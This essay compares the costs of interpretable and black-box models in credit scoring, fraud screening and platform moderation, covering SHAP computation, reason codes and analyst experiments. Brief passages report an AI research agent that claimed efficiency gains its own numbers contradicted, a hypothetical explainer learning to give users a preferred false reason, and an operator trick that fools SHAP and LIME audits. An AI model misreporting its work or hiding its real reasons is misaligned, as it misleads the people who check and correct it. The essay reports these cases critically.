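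The same method gives 1.1 extra defaulters per 100 for the logistic model with 518 variables. The five-variable model needs no such assumption, because Blattner and colleagues report approvals directly. In a simulated good economy, boosted trees approved 53.4 percent of eventual defaulters. The five-variable model approved 63.2 percent of them, and slightly fewer of the people who repaid than boosted trees did. The table uses the invented loss of $5,000 per bad loan from the last section.

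| Share of applicants who would default | Additive model, general datasets (AUC 0.917 → 0.900) | Logistic model, 518 credit variables (0.867 → 0.863) | Linear model, five credit variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | $3 | $24 |
| 10% | $24 | $6 | $49 |
| 15% | $37 | $9 | $73 |

The invented lender saved $19.50 per decision before any overhead. With the long logistic model, it would keep more than half of that even if 15 percent of applicants defaulted. With the five-variable model, it would lose the whole saving in every row of the table. The gap of 0.017 from the general datasets would cancel the saving once roughly 8 percent of applicants defaulted.

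These amounts are proportional to the loss on a bad loan. For a lender that loses $500 per default, every figure is a tenth as large, and even a model with five variables would preserve most of the saving. Operators who say that interpretable models are too expensive could therefore be right about large loans scored on very few variables, but wrong about small loans or long additive formulas.

### A complex model under targeted checks

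Blattner and colleagues compare two ways of regulating a lender. The regulator can require a model simple enough to read in full, or let the lender use a black box and check a short summary of it. They treat this as a delegation problem, in which the lender builds the model and the regulator, whose goals differ slightly, sets limits on it.

In their first test, the lender wants the most accurate score. The regulator also wants accuracy, but it dislikes a difference in average scores between minority and majority applicants. The regulator can't follow boosted trees with 518 variables. It can, however, ask for an explanation in the form of a linear regression that summarises how the scores depend on five variables. The procedure has four steps:

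1. The regulator chooses the five variables.
2. It works out what weight each variable would have in a summary of the model it would prefer.
3. It allows the lender to use any model whose summary has those weights.
4. The lender picks the most accurate model that passes.

The lender's best response is to keep everything in its own model that the summary doesn't cover:

permitted score = lender's score − summary of lender's score + summary of regulator's score

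The result depends on which five variables the regulator picks. A *general explainer* uses the variables that best predict repayment, such as the percentage of accounts with late payments. In the summary of the lender's preferred model, ten extra percentage points on that variable add about 2.6 points to the predicted default rate, and the regulator cuts this to 1.4. The score never uses minority status, but a *targeted explainer* uses the variables that best predict it, such as the average credit card limit.

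Blattner and colleagues then approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 percent, and compared approval rates for the two groups.

| Model | Majority's lead in approval rate, percentage points | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no regulation | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable model chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
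| Boosted trees, general explainer | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted explainer | about 0 | 0.1031 |

The unregulated black box was the most accurate model but also the least equal. Requiring a five-variable model reduced the inequality but lost a lot of accuracy. Boosted trees with a targeted check were more accurate and more equal than both five-variable models, which supports Kleinberg and Mullainathan's claim about simple rules.

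The targeted check worked because it affected only the part of the model that the lender and the regulator disagreed about. The lender could still use the other variables, and their interactions, to tell good borrowers from bad ones. A five-variable model discards that information for every applicant, even where the two sides agree.

The black box doesn't always win. Blattner and colleagues prove a condition for it, in which f is the score the lender would choose and r is the score the regulator would choose. The regulator does better with a checked black box whenever

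leftover(f − r) < leftover(r)

where "leftover" is the squared error that remains after the best possible linear fit with the permitted handful of variables. The left side is the disagreement that the check fails to catch, and the right side is what the regulator's own ideal score loses when it has to be simple.

The inequality can reverse. If the ideal score is already nearly simple, the right side is close to zero and an interpretable model loses almost nothing. If the lender's interests differ greatly from the regulator's, or their disagreement involves many variables in complicated ways, a five-variable check misses too much of it. The regulator can also check the wrong part of the model. Blattner and colleagues give the example of credit secured on a home, which can be a good sign in a boom and a bad one in a downturn. If the regulator checks only how the model treats past defaults,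 the lender remains free to reward such credit.

Their second test covers this kind of disagreement, with a regulator that wants accuracy in a downturn. They assumed that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently refused would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. In bad times, the model with a targeted check had a lower squared error than the lender's five-variable model, 0.156 against 0.196. In good times its error was higher, 0.125 against 0.104, because the regulator makes the lender predict more defaults. It still made better approvals, accepting 55.8 percent of eventual defaulters, against 63.2 percent for the lender's model, and slightly more of the people who repaid.

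The results are limited evidence for black boxes in general. The main comparison is with a five-variable model, though Blattner and colleagues report the same pattern with ten and twenty variables. A regulator might get a better result by applying the same targeted check to the 518-term linear model, which starts out almost as accurate as the boosted trees. The repayment records cover only people who received a card, and the researchers estimated minority status from names and addresses. They also assume that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, which is optimistic for most supervisors.

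The targeted check also reduces accuracy. It raised the squared error by about 10 percent, to the same level as a model that uses only a commercial credit score. That loss comes from changing who gets approved, not from explaining the model. A lender that only had to report the five weights, without changing them, would lose no accuracy. Since Regulation B no longer contains an effects test, a US regulator would need another legal basis to impose such weights.

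### Germany's new credit score

A large credit bureau now uses a short, public formula. SCHUFA, a private company with data on more than 68 million people in Germany, reformed its scoring on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new score replaces the company's previous basic score, and people can see the criteria and calculate the result themselves, according to Fiedler (2026) in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. It has 12 criteria and runs from 100 to 999, according to the news aggregator Particle.news in *Schufa to Launch Simpler, Transparent Credit Score With Free Digital Access*.

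Twelve criteria are much closer to five variables than to 518, so if German files resembled the American ones, using so few could noticeably reduce accuracy. The comparison is loose, though, because one well-designed criterion can combine several facts, and a bank can add what it knows about its own customers to the score it buys.

The launch alone isn't enough to determine how much accuracy SCHUFA gave up, if any. Someone would have to calculate the old and new scores for the same past borrowers and compare how well each separates those who defaulted from those who repaid, which SCHUFA could do with historical files. Testing the new score on loans that banks approve with it takes longer. With the 24-month window that Blattner and colleagues used, results for even the first day's loans wouldn't be available before March 2028.

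Adoption by lenders would be indirect evidence of the new score's accuracy, since a bank would have reason to avoid a score that lost it money. The trade association BIIA reported before the launch that only a few banks and companies were using the score. SCHUFA had postponed the launch to 2026, and its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, expected enough companies to have switched by the end of the first quarter. Lenders could be slow to switch because they doubt the score's accuracy, or just as well because they have to change their software and thresholds.

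People aren't necessarily satisfied with a formula just because they can calculate it. In June 2026, the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) published *Der neue SCHUFA-Score*, a report on complaints about the transparency of the new scoring. The federation points out that people regularly face credit checks even when they open a bank account or sign a mobile phone contract.

### When staff prefer the less accurate model

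A model's extra accuracy helps only if people act on its output. *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models* (Hammann and Wouters, 2025) studied this with 40 cost experts at a German car manufacturer. They had to estimate how a design change, such as adding a panoramic roof, would affect the cost of a car still in development.

The experts could choose among three models. The easiest to explain bases its estimate on the costs of similar past products, the next is a linear regression, and the hardest to explain uses boosted trees. Hammann and Wouters tested the models on the company's own data and confirmed that accuracy rose in that order. Each expert then considered 16 versions of the task in a session of about an hour.

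The experts preferred the boosted trees in only a few situations. Mostly they chose one of the two simpler models, even though they knew it was less accurate. Explainability mattered more to them in four circumstances:

- The project was unpredictable.
- The estimate covered a complete car instead of one assembly, such as the engine.
- The design was far over its target cost, by 20 percent instead of 5.
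- Development was at an early stage.

Hammann and Wouters attribute the pattern to experts' need to work with the model. When a design is 20 percent too expensive, the expert has to tell colleagues where the money goes and what would happen if they changed a part. A slightly more precise total doesn't help with that. In an early or unpredictable project, the inputs are partly guesses, so the extra precision may not be real.

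Hammann and Wouters studied the stated preferences of experts at one company, most of whom had little experience with machine learning. The study doesn't show that the experts' choices led to better cost estimates. Hammann and Wouters also measured the importance of explainability both directly and indirectly and got different results, so they advise caution with the indirect measure.

For a bank, the closest parallel is the gray band, where a loan officer has to weigh the score against the rest of the file and may need to defend the decision. If officers ignore a black-box model whose scores they can't question, the bank loses little by giving them an additive model instead. Where software approves or refuses applications by itself, no officer uses the score, so the bank doesn't have this reason to accept a less accurate model.

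## The cost of producing an explanation for each decision

The hypothetical lender budgeted five cents for each explanation. If the lender keeps a black-box model, the actual cost depends on the explanation method and how many decisions the lender explains. Cheaper methods aren't always less faithful to the model.

### What a Shapley value measures

Many methods explain a single score by estimating *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a widely used version for machine learning, divides the difference between one applicant's score and a typical score among the variables in the same way. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neural network that assesses a mortgage applicant. The higher the Shapley value for his record of repaying earlier loans, the more that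 record affected the network's assessment.

Suppose a model estimates the chance of default from two variables, and the bank works out what the model would estimate from only some of them.

| What the model knows about the applicant | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Missed payments only | 16% |
| Both | 26% |

The bank can reveal the variables in two orders. If income comes first, it adds 4 percentage points and missed payments then add 12. If missed payments come first, they add 6 points and income then adds 10. Each variable's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 7 points for income and 9 for missed payments. These add up to 16, the difference between her 26 percent and the typical 10 percent.

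The general formula for variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that leaves out i. |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the model's score when it is given only those variables. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second is the change in score when i is added to S.

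A model usually can't score a form with blanks, so the bank has to choose what to put in place of missing information. It can fill each blank with other applicants' values and average the results, but this can produce impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of filler often dominates the explanation. Their method, *GRAIL*, which explains models that analyze heartbeats and other signals, instead generates a realistic replacement for each missing part.

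A dishonest operator can also exploit unrealistic cases. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on SHAP and LIME. The operator's software recognises the artificial cases and sends them to a harmless second model, so the resulting explanation hides a bias in the real model.

### Shortcuts and what they give up

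An exact calculation has to score the applicant with every possible subset of the variables. Each added variable doubles the number of subsets, so 30 variables have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. At a million predictions a second, the computer would need 18 minutes for one applicant, or 30 hours if it filled in the missing variables with values from 100 other people each time. For the 518 credit variables that Blattner and colleagues used, the number of subsets has 156 digits.

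An additive model avoids the problem because its variables don't interact, so each adds the same amount regardless of the order in which they are added. The Shapley value for income is then the height of the income curve at this applicant's income minus the curve's average height across the comparison group. Lenders with more complex models need a shortcut to calculate Shapley values.

One shortcut is to try a random selection of orders. For each order, the software starts with a blank form, reveals one variable at a time and notes how the score changes, which takes 31 predictions for 30 variables. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. Menadjiev and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. With 128 orders, the noise was about 14 percent of the average contribution, and the ranking of the parts had a correlation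 of 0.98 with the ranking from their longest run. A lender with 30 variables would need 3,968 predictions for 128 orders, plus repeats if it averages over several fillers. The remaining error is unlikely to change the main reason for a refusal, but it could swap the fourth and fifth reasons, and the refusal letter might list only one of them.

Sampling can also produce different reasons for the same person on different days. Warnecke and colleagues ran several methods three times on identical inputs. In a detector of malicious PDF files with 135 variables, two runs of SHAP shared on average only about four of their ten most important variables. LIME, which scores randomly altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear formula to the results, did little better. A bank could fix the random numbers so that a repeat run gives the same answer. That would make the letters consistent, but the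 bank would need more samples to make them more accurate.

For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes Shapley values without working through every subset of variables. Each path through a tree tests only a few variables, so the software can count how many orders lead to each endpoint instead of listing them. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, checked the results for boosted trees on 50 cases and found that the contributions added up to the model's raw score to within a few millionths. TreeSHAP works only on trees, which is its main limitation. The raw score is also a logarithm of the odds, so a lender can rank the contributions but can't directly tell the applicant how many percentage points each one added.

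Even an exact explanation can change when the inputs barely do. Tolay's models detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 variables. He changed some inputs very slightly, kept only the changes that left the prediction almost the same, and compared the five most important variables before and after. For boosted trees, the typical pair of explanations shared four of the five. For a single tree and for a random forest, which combines many trees trained on different samples of the data, the typical pair shared all five. Since TreeSHAP reproduces the boosted trees so closely, the instability probably comes from the model. A lender with such a model might send two nearly identical applicants letters that differ in one reason.

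An operator can also train a second neural network to predict the Shapley values in one step. Menadjiev and colleagues' full method takes 17.9 seconds to explain one heartbeat, and their trained network takes roughly 18 milliseconds. They measured faithfulness by removing each part of the signal and checking whether the model reacted most to the parts the explanation ranked highest. On real heartbeats, the full method scored 0.872, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the trained network scored 0.556. The twelve existing methods in their main comparison scored between 0.43 and 0.66 on heartbeats, so the trained network loses most of the full method's advantage.

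The software adjusts the network's contributions to add up exactly to the model's output, so a correct total is no evidence that the output is divided correctly among them. The operator also has to retrain the network whenever it updates the model, which is a fixed cost.

### How long the computation takes

Tolay timed TreeSHAP on one Windows PC, first on single cases and then on larger batches of up to 5,000.

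| Model and batch | Prediction time | Explanation time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, 1 case | 0.05 ms | 1.3 ms | 25 |
| Single tree, 5,000 cases | 0.43 ms | 5.6 s | 13,026 |
| Boosted trees, 1 case | 0.27 ms | 3.3 ms | 12 |
| Boosted trees, 5,000 cases | 4.1 ms | 1.5 s | 358 |
| Random forest, 1 case | 14 ms | 126 ms | 9 |
| Random forest, 5,000 cases | 25 ms | 701 s | 28,217 |

Explaining the random forest's decisions takes 28,000 times as long as making them, mainly because the computer can predict 5,000 cases almost as quickly as one, while each explanation takes about 0.14 seconds however many are produced. The single tree has a ratio of 13,026, even though each of its explanations takes only about a millisecond. An analyst could also explain the tree's decision by following the case's path through it.

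At the batch speeds, a million explanations would take five minutes with the boosted trees and 39 hours with the random forest. On a computer that rents for $5 an hour, they would cost about $0.41 with the boosted trees and $195 with the random forest. An allowance of five cents per explanation totals $50,000, so even with the random forest, nearly all of it would be left for software, checking and sending letters.

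The choice of model thus matters far more than the decision to explain. The forest's explanations took 476 times as long as those of the boosted trees, probably in large part because its trees were up to 20 levels deep instead of 8. The boosted trees also missed slightly fewer attacks, but they raised false alarms on 0.46 percent of harmless traffic, compared with the forest's 0.23 percent. An operator that compares models only on accuracy might not notice that one takes much longer to explain.

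Tolay worked alone on one machine and timed each batch of 5,000 explanations only once. Lenders may also use many more than 39 variables, and computing time can grow faster than the amount of data. On a lighter setting, the full method of Menadjiev and colleagues took 2.4 seconds with one electrocardiogram lead, or trace, and 94.4 seconds with three.

The most alarming explanation times are old and come from unusually large inputs. In 2019 Warnecke and colleagues reported that LEMNA, an explanation method designed for security software, took about an hour to explain a detector's verdict on an Android app with 530,000 variables. On that detector, LEMNA averaged more than 11 minutes per app, while layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 13 milliseconds. The faster method works backwards through the neural network once instead of testing many altered copies of the input. It was also more faithful,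 in that removing the features it ranked highest weakened the detector's verdict more than removing those LEMNA ranked highest.

However, layer-wise relevance propagation requires access to the network's internals. An outside auditor, or a bank that buys its scores from another company, may only be able to submit cases and see the results. They would then have to use one of the slower methods, so keeping the model secret adds to the time each explanation takes.

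### When a decision has to wait

If a loan officer or a doctor needs the explanation before deciding, the time to compute it adds to the wait. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore include both the consistency of explanations and total response time in *RISED*, a framework for testing medical decision systems before hospitals use them. They observe that engineers usually handle speed while data scientists report accuracy, a split they consider potentially unsafe where staff act on the output immediately. Even then, a computation of 3 or 126 milliseconds adds little to the time a person takes to read the result.

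Card payments have the tightest time limit. *A Dual-Path Generative Framework for Zero-Day Fraud Detection in Banking Systems* (2026) gives a limit of under 50 milliseconds for high-frequency payment systems and calls computing Shapley values for every transaction prohibitive. It proposes explaining only unusual transactions about which the system is very uncertain. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) recommends TreeSHAP for every transaction within the same 50 milliseconds. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because the first assumes the exact calculation over all subsets of features. In Tolay's timings, one explanation for boosted trees would easily fit within the limit, but one for the random forest would not.

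The second proposal also adds a slower explanation, called a *counterfactual*, for disputed payments and those an analyst reviews, an estimated 2 to 5 percent of blocked transactions. It describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a smaller amount or a familiar merchant. Producing it takes about 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters once the customer is already on the phone.

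A lender has 30 days to send a refusal notice, so it can run the explanations overnight or wait until someone asks. Suppose it receives a million applications, refuses 300,000 and gets 30,000 requests for reasons. With Tolay's random forest, explaining every decision would take 39 hours of computing, explaining only the refusals would take 12, and answering the requests would take just over one. The lender can explain a decision later only if it has kept the inputs and the model version, which is part of the work of recording decisions.

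Explaining fewer cases saves money, but the rule for choosing them determines which mistakes the operator can find. Tolay tried several rules on a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases:

- Explaining only the cases that the model called attacks cut the work by about 51 percent, but covered none of the attacks it missed.
- Explaining only uncertain cases cut the work by more than 99.5 percent and covered almost no attacks at all, because most of the missed attacks were not close calls.
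- Explaining every predicted attack, plus any other case above a low risk threshold, covered about 95 percent of the missed attacks and cut the work by 15 to 23 percent.

On the original data, where about 95 percent of cases were attacks, the last rule saved less than 3 percent.

A lender that explains only refusals meets its duty to applicants but does not learn why it approved people who later defaulted. A fraud system that explains only uncertain cases has a worse gap, because if it wrongly blocks a customer's card with high confidence, it produces no explanation for the person most likely to complain, unless a complaint also triggers one.

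### Reason codes in American lending

US lenders usually turn these calculations into the reason codes that appear in refusal notices. Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, lenders can choose the codes by several methods. For example, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark. Lenders can work out the averages in advance, so for each notice they only need to subtract the applicant's points from the average for each factor and sort the results.

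Suppose the bank simply refused everyone below 660, including the car-loan applicant with her 610 points. The averages here are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average at the passing mark | Difference | Average of all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the same job | 30 | 45 | −15 | 25 | +5 |
| Income | 40 | 35 | +5 | 20 | +20 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −20 | −40 | −40 | −20 |

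The first method gives her two reasons, missed payments and then a short time in her job. The second gives only missed payments, because she has been in her job longer than the average applicant. Both calculations describe the model correctly. For a points table or an additive model, the differences are exactly the Shapley values measured against each group, so choosing a method means choosing which group to compare her with. The first comparison is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what kept her from getting a loan.

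A lender with a black-box model can use Shapley values instead of the differences, which requires the computation described above. The remaining loss of faithfulness comes from the phrases. If hundreds of variables share a few dozen codes, the lender has to add up the contributions behind each code before ranking the codes. Someone also has to decide which variables belong together, but only once for each model version rather than for each letter.

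### Billions of statements of reasons

Online platforms explain far more decisions than lenders do. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services that remove or restrict a user's content to tell the user why in a *statement of reasons*. Online platforms must also submit these statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. The database received about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 245 every second. The platforms reported 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

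If people wrote these statements at one minute each, the work would take 63 million hours, or about 60,000 people working full time for those six months. Platforms can keep up only because software fills in a form with fields such as the type of restriction and the ground for it. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) call the system "automated transparency". Many of the statements concern product listings rather than posts. According to an independent website also called *DSA Transparency Database*, which regroups the Commission's data, a few marketplaces dominate, and Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of listings a month.

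The database shows that platforms can explain every decision if the explanations can be generic. The most common ground in the Commission's count is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which gives a seller little idea of what to change. Kaushal and colleagues, and several later studies, found that platforms often chose broad categories and cited their terms of service without naming the clause. Users may have received more detail than the database shows. Other researchers have since done some of the work the platforms skipped, using language models to work out which clause a platform probably meant.

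The Commission introduced standard templates for platforms' periodic transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the 630 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Earlier studies had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but not in the matching database entries.

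Platforms must submit statements to the public database "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat did so practically the same day, and YouTube generally took one day. The median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X, which submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period. These figures cover only submissions to the database, not how long users waited to hear why a post had disappeared. Because several large platforms submitted within a day, the cost of producing a statement is unlikely to explain the delays at TikTok and X.

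### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write an explanation that reads better than a reason code. Providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word. At $10 per million output tokens, a 300-token explanation costs $0.003, so 300,000 refusal letters would cost $900. Reading a file of 3,000 tokens at $2 per million would add $0.006 per letter. At 100 tokens a second, the model writes the explanation in three seconds. If it first works through 3,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, that adds 30 seconds and $0.03. These prices and speeds are illustrative, but at these levels neither the expense nor the delay would be a problem for a lender with 30 days to reply.

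It is harder to ensure that the written reason is the real one. In *A Survey of Explainable AI*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe how a separate explaining model could go wrong. Suppose a faulty self-driving car stops whenever it rains, but users prefer to hear that it stopped for a red light. An explaining model trained on their ratings may learn to give that reason. Gomes and colleagues expect a model that produces its decision and explanation together to stay truthful, but a language model that does both can still give a plausible reason that wasn't what the decision depended on.

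A fluent justification can contradict the evidence it rests on, as shown by research agents, which are language models that search the literature, run experiments and write reports. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which these agents' citations were accurate only 40 to 80 percent of the time. It also discusses a report by Sakana's agent, The AI Scientist, which was asked to find a way to train neural networks with fewer resources. The agent's method used 23 percent more computation and 18 percent more time, yet its report claimed improved efficiency on the grounds that accuracy had risen. Neither example tests whether a lender's model gives its true reason for a refusal, but both are grounds for caution.

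A lender could test its own model by changing one fact in an application and running it again. If the decision changes but neither version of the reasons mentions that fact, the reasons left out something that affected the decision. Testing 20 facts this way would take 20 more runs. At 300 tokens each, the writing alone would cost $0.06, 20 times the cost of the original reason.

Rasheed and colleagues argue more generally that checking an output by hand "can easily cost more than generation". In their example, the evaluators of The AI Scientist spent hours reconstructing what the agent had done from code and logs, an effort comparable to doing the research themselves. This is a single case in a position paper, which doesn't measure the effort of checking across many systems. But checking a refusal letter can also cost more than generating it. If a loan officer who earns $40 an hour spends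 two minutes checking a letter, the bank pays $1.33, more than 400 times the cost of generating the letter.

Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent record, as it works, which evidence supports each claim, so that software can do most of the checking in milliseconds. A bank can do something similar with less effort, but only if a conventional model made the decision. It can compute the contributions with TreeSHAP, choose the main reasons, and use the language model only to put them into plain words. Software can then compare the factors named in the letter with the ones the bank selected. If the language model itself made the decision, the bank has no separate list of contributions to compare with the letter and must pay for repeated tests or staff time instead.

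## The time people spend reading and writing reasons

Staff time is far more expensive than computing, but an operator pays for it only when staff see a case, so the cost depends mostly on how many decisions the software makes alone.

### How many decisions reach staff

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) describe how a large, unnamed online merchant screens purchases for fraud. A random forest gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves everything below 500, which covers 82.1 percent of transactions, and rejects everything above 617, another 3.2 percent. Human fraud analysts review the remaining 14.7 percent.

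Under the merchant's own rules, analysts also review some transactions with scores outside that range, which make up 6.2 percent of the total. If the 14.7 percent doesn't already include these, analysts see about 21 percent of transactions. Either way, giving analysts explanations adds no reading time to at least 79 percent of the merchant's decisions.

Staff review the cases the model is least sure about. An explanation could help an analyst settle these cases faster, or it could be one more thing to read. Researchers from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, took part in two experiments on this question. Both used the merchant's transactions and the same three professional analysts, but their conclusions differed.

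### The first fraud experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, took 1,300 transactions from the review band and chose them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could only accept or decline each one. They worked through three stages:

1. For 200 transactions, they saw only the data, such as the addresses, the items and the history of the card.
2. For another 200, they also saw the model's score.
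3. For the last 900, they saw the data, the score and an explanation, with 300 transactions for each of three methods.

The methods were LIME, the tree version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, another method for tree models. All three explanations used the same format on screen, listing the six facts that affected the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
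|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The analysts were slowest and most accurate with the data alone. With the score, they were 15 seconds faster per case but barely more accurate than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy and keep most of the time saved, which would make them well worth having.

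But the evidence for that recovery is weak. None of the explanations improved accuracy over the score alone by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy in samples of 200 and 300 decisions can easily differ by up to nine percentage points by chance, and the largest gain was 8.7 points. Even the drop from 62 to 51 percent was significant only under a lenient test, with a one-in-ten chance of finding a difference when none exists.

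LIME and TreeInterpreter explanations shared on average fewer than a quarter of their listed facts, so an analyst who checked every fact would have checked mostly different ones depending on the method. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available facts, and one of them appeared in about 90 percent of its explanations. The analysts rated LIME lower than the other two methods for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it.

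### The second fraud experiment

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They used 500 transactions per condition and kept the review band's actual fraud rate of 15 percent. Analysts could now escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, who might research it further or contact the customer.

The researchers added two kinds of fake explanation as controls. One listed facts picked at random from those available to the model. The other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or whether the amount contained the digit 4. If analysts do just as well with fake explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

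The researchers also measured errors in money, since blocking a good customer and letting a thief through don't cost the merchant the same. Their measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions. With the values they chose, it works out as

regret = (0.8 × value of good purchases blocked + 3 × value of fraud let through) ÷ (4 × value of all good purchases)

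The 4 in the denominator is the value of a good purchase plus three times that value in future business from the customer. Blocking a good purchase costs 0.8 times its value, because the merchant has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the future business. A fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, which includes the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

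Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. If she blocks 10 good ones and misses 8 fraudulent ones, she costs the merchant $800 + $2,400 = $3,200 out of a possible $34,000, a regret of 9.4 percent.

The average times in the table include ten minutes for every escalated case, which the researchers estimated from conversations with the analysts. The last column shows the analysts' own time, without those minutes.

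| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Average seconds | Analyst's own seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
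| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score saved 28 seconds per case, about 22 of which came from analysts escalating fewer cases. Explanations then added 6 to 16 seconds, and the increase was statistically significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. No explanation reduced regret or escalations. Regret didn't differ significantly between any of the conditions, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of other values for the costs of each error.

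The analysts rated the quality of their information much lower with the fake explanations than with the real ones, but their decisions were about as good.

The analysts were sure of their decision 24 percent of the time with the score alone and 36 percent of the time with LIME, the condition with the highest regret. The difference in regret may be due to chance, but the extra confidence clearly didn't come from better decisions, so asking the analysts whether explanations helped would have given a misleading answer.

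### Why the two experiments disagree

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is uncommon. In the second experiment, someone who approved every transaction would have been 85 percent accurate, more than the analysts in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, that person would have cost the merchant about 13 percent of its possible revenue, more than the analysts did.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, though, because Amarasinghe and colleagues also reported accuracy, which rose when analysts saw the score but fell in the first experiment. The share of fraud doesn't explain the difference by simple arithmetic either. Applying the first experiment's error rates to a sample with 15 percent fraud gives an accuracy of 77 percent with the data alone, 72 percent with the score, and between 78 and 81 percent with explanations. Data alone no longer gives the highest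 accuracy, but seeing the score still appears to reduce accuracy.

So either the analysts behaved differently or chance played a large part. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial mix of cases in the first experiment misled the analysts, who don't expect half of the transactions they review to be fraudulent. They approved roughly three-quarters of the transactions, even though half were fraud. The option to escalate also changed the task, because analysts no longer had to guess in the hardest cases. The second experiment better indicates the merchant's real costs because it had more cases, a realistic mix and a measure that reflects money.

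In both experiments, every analyst went through the stages in the same order, so some of the time that the score seemed to save may be due to practice. Practice is less likely to explain the slowdown that followed, because people usually get faster at a task as they repeat it. Within the last stage, SHAP came first and the fake explanations last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then.

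### What three analysts can show

The three analysts were the partner organisation's entire staff for this work. Each made hundreds of decisions, enough for a reasonable estimate of how explanations affected this team, but not of how another team would respond.

Interviews showed that the three analysts used explanations differently. One looked at an explanation more closely only if explanations had kept making sense in light of experience. Another stopped using them when they didn't make sense and worked faster as a result. The third read every explanation carefully and double-checked it. Three analysts like the third would probably have slowed down more. The main results still held when the researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts, with SHAP adding about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter about 14.

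The slowdown may be larger than it would be in everyday use. At least some analysts seem to have checked the listed facts more thoroughly than they would at work. They also got no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when to trust an explanation.

Despite its size, the second experiment has an advantage over many others because it separates the effect of the explanation from that of the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues contrast it with a study by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with an explained prediction than with no prediction, but no group saw the prediction alone, so it is unclear whether the explanation helped.

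### What the slowdown would cost

The three real explanation methods added an average of 12 seconds per reviewed case. If an analyst costs $40 an hour, the added time costs about 14 cents per case. Averaged over all transactions, including those no analyst sees, the cost is about 2 cents each, or nearly 3 cents if analysts review 21 percent of them.

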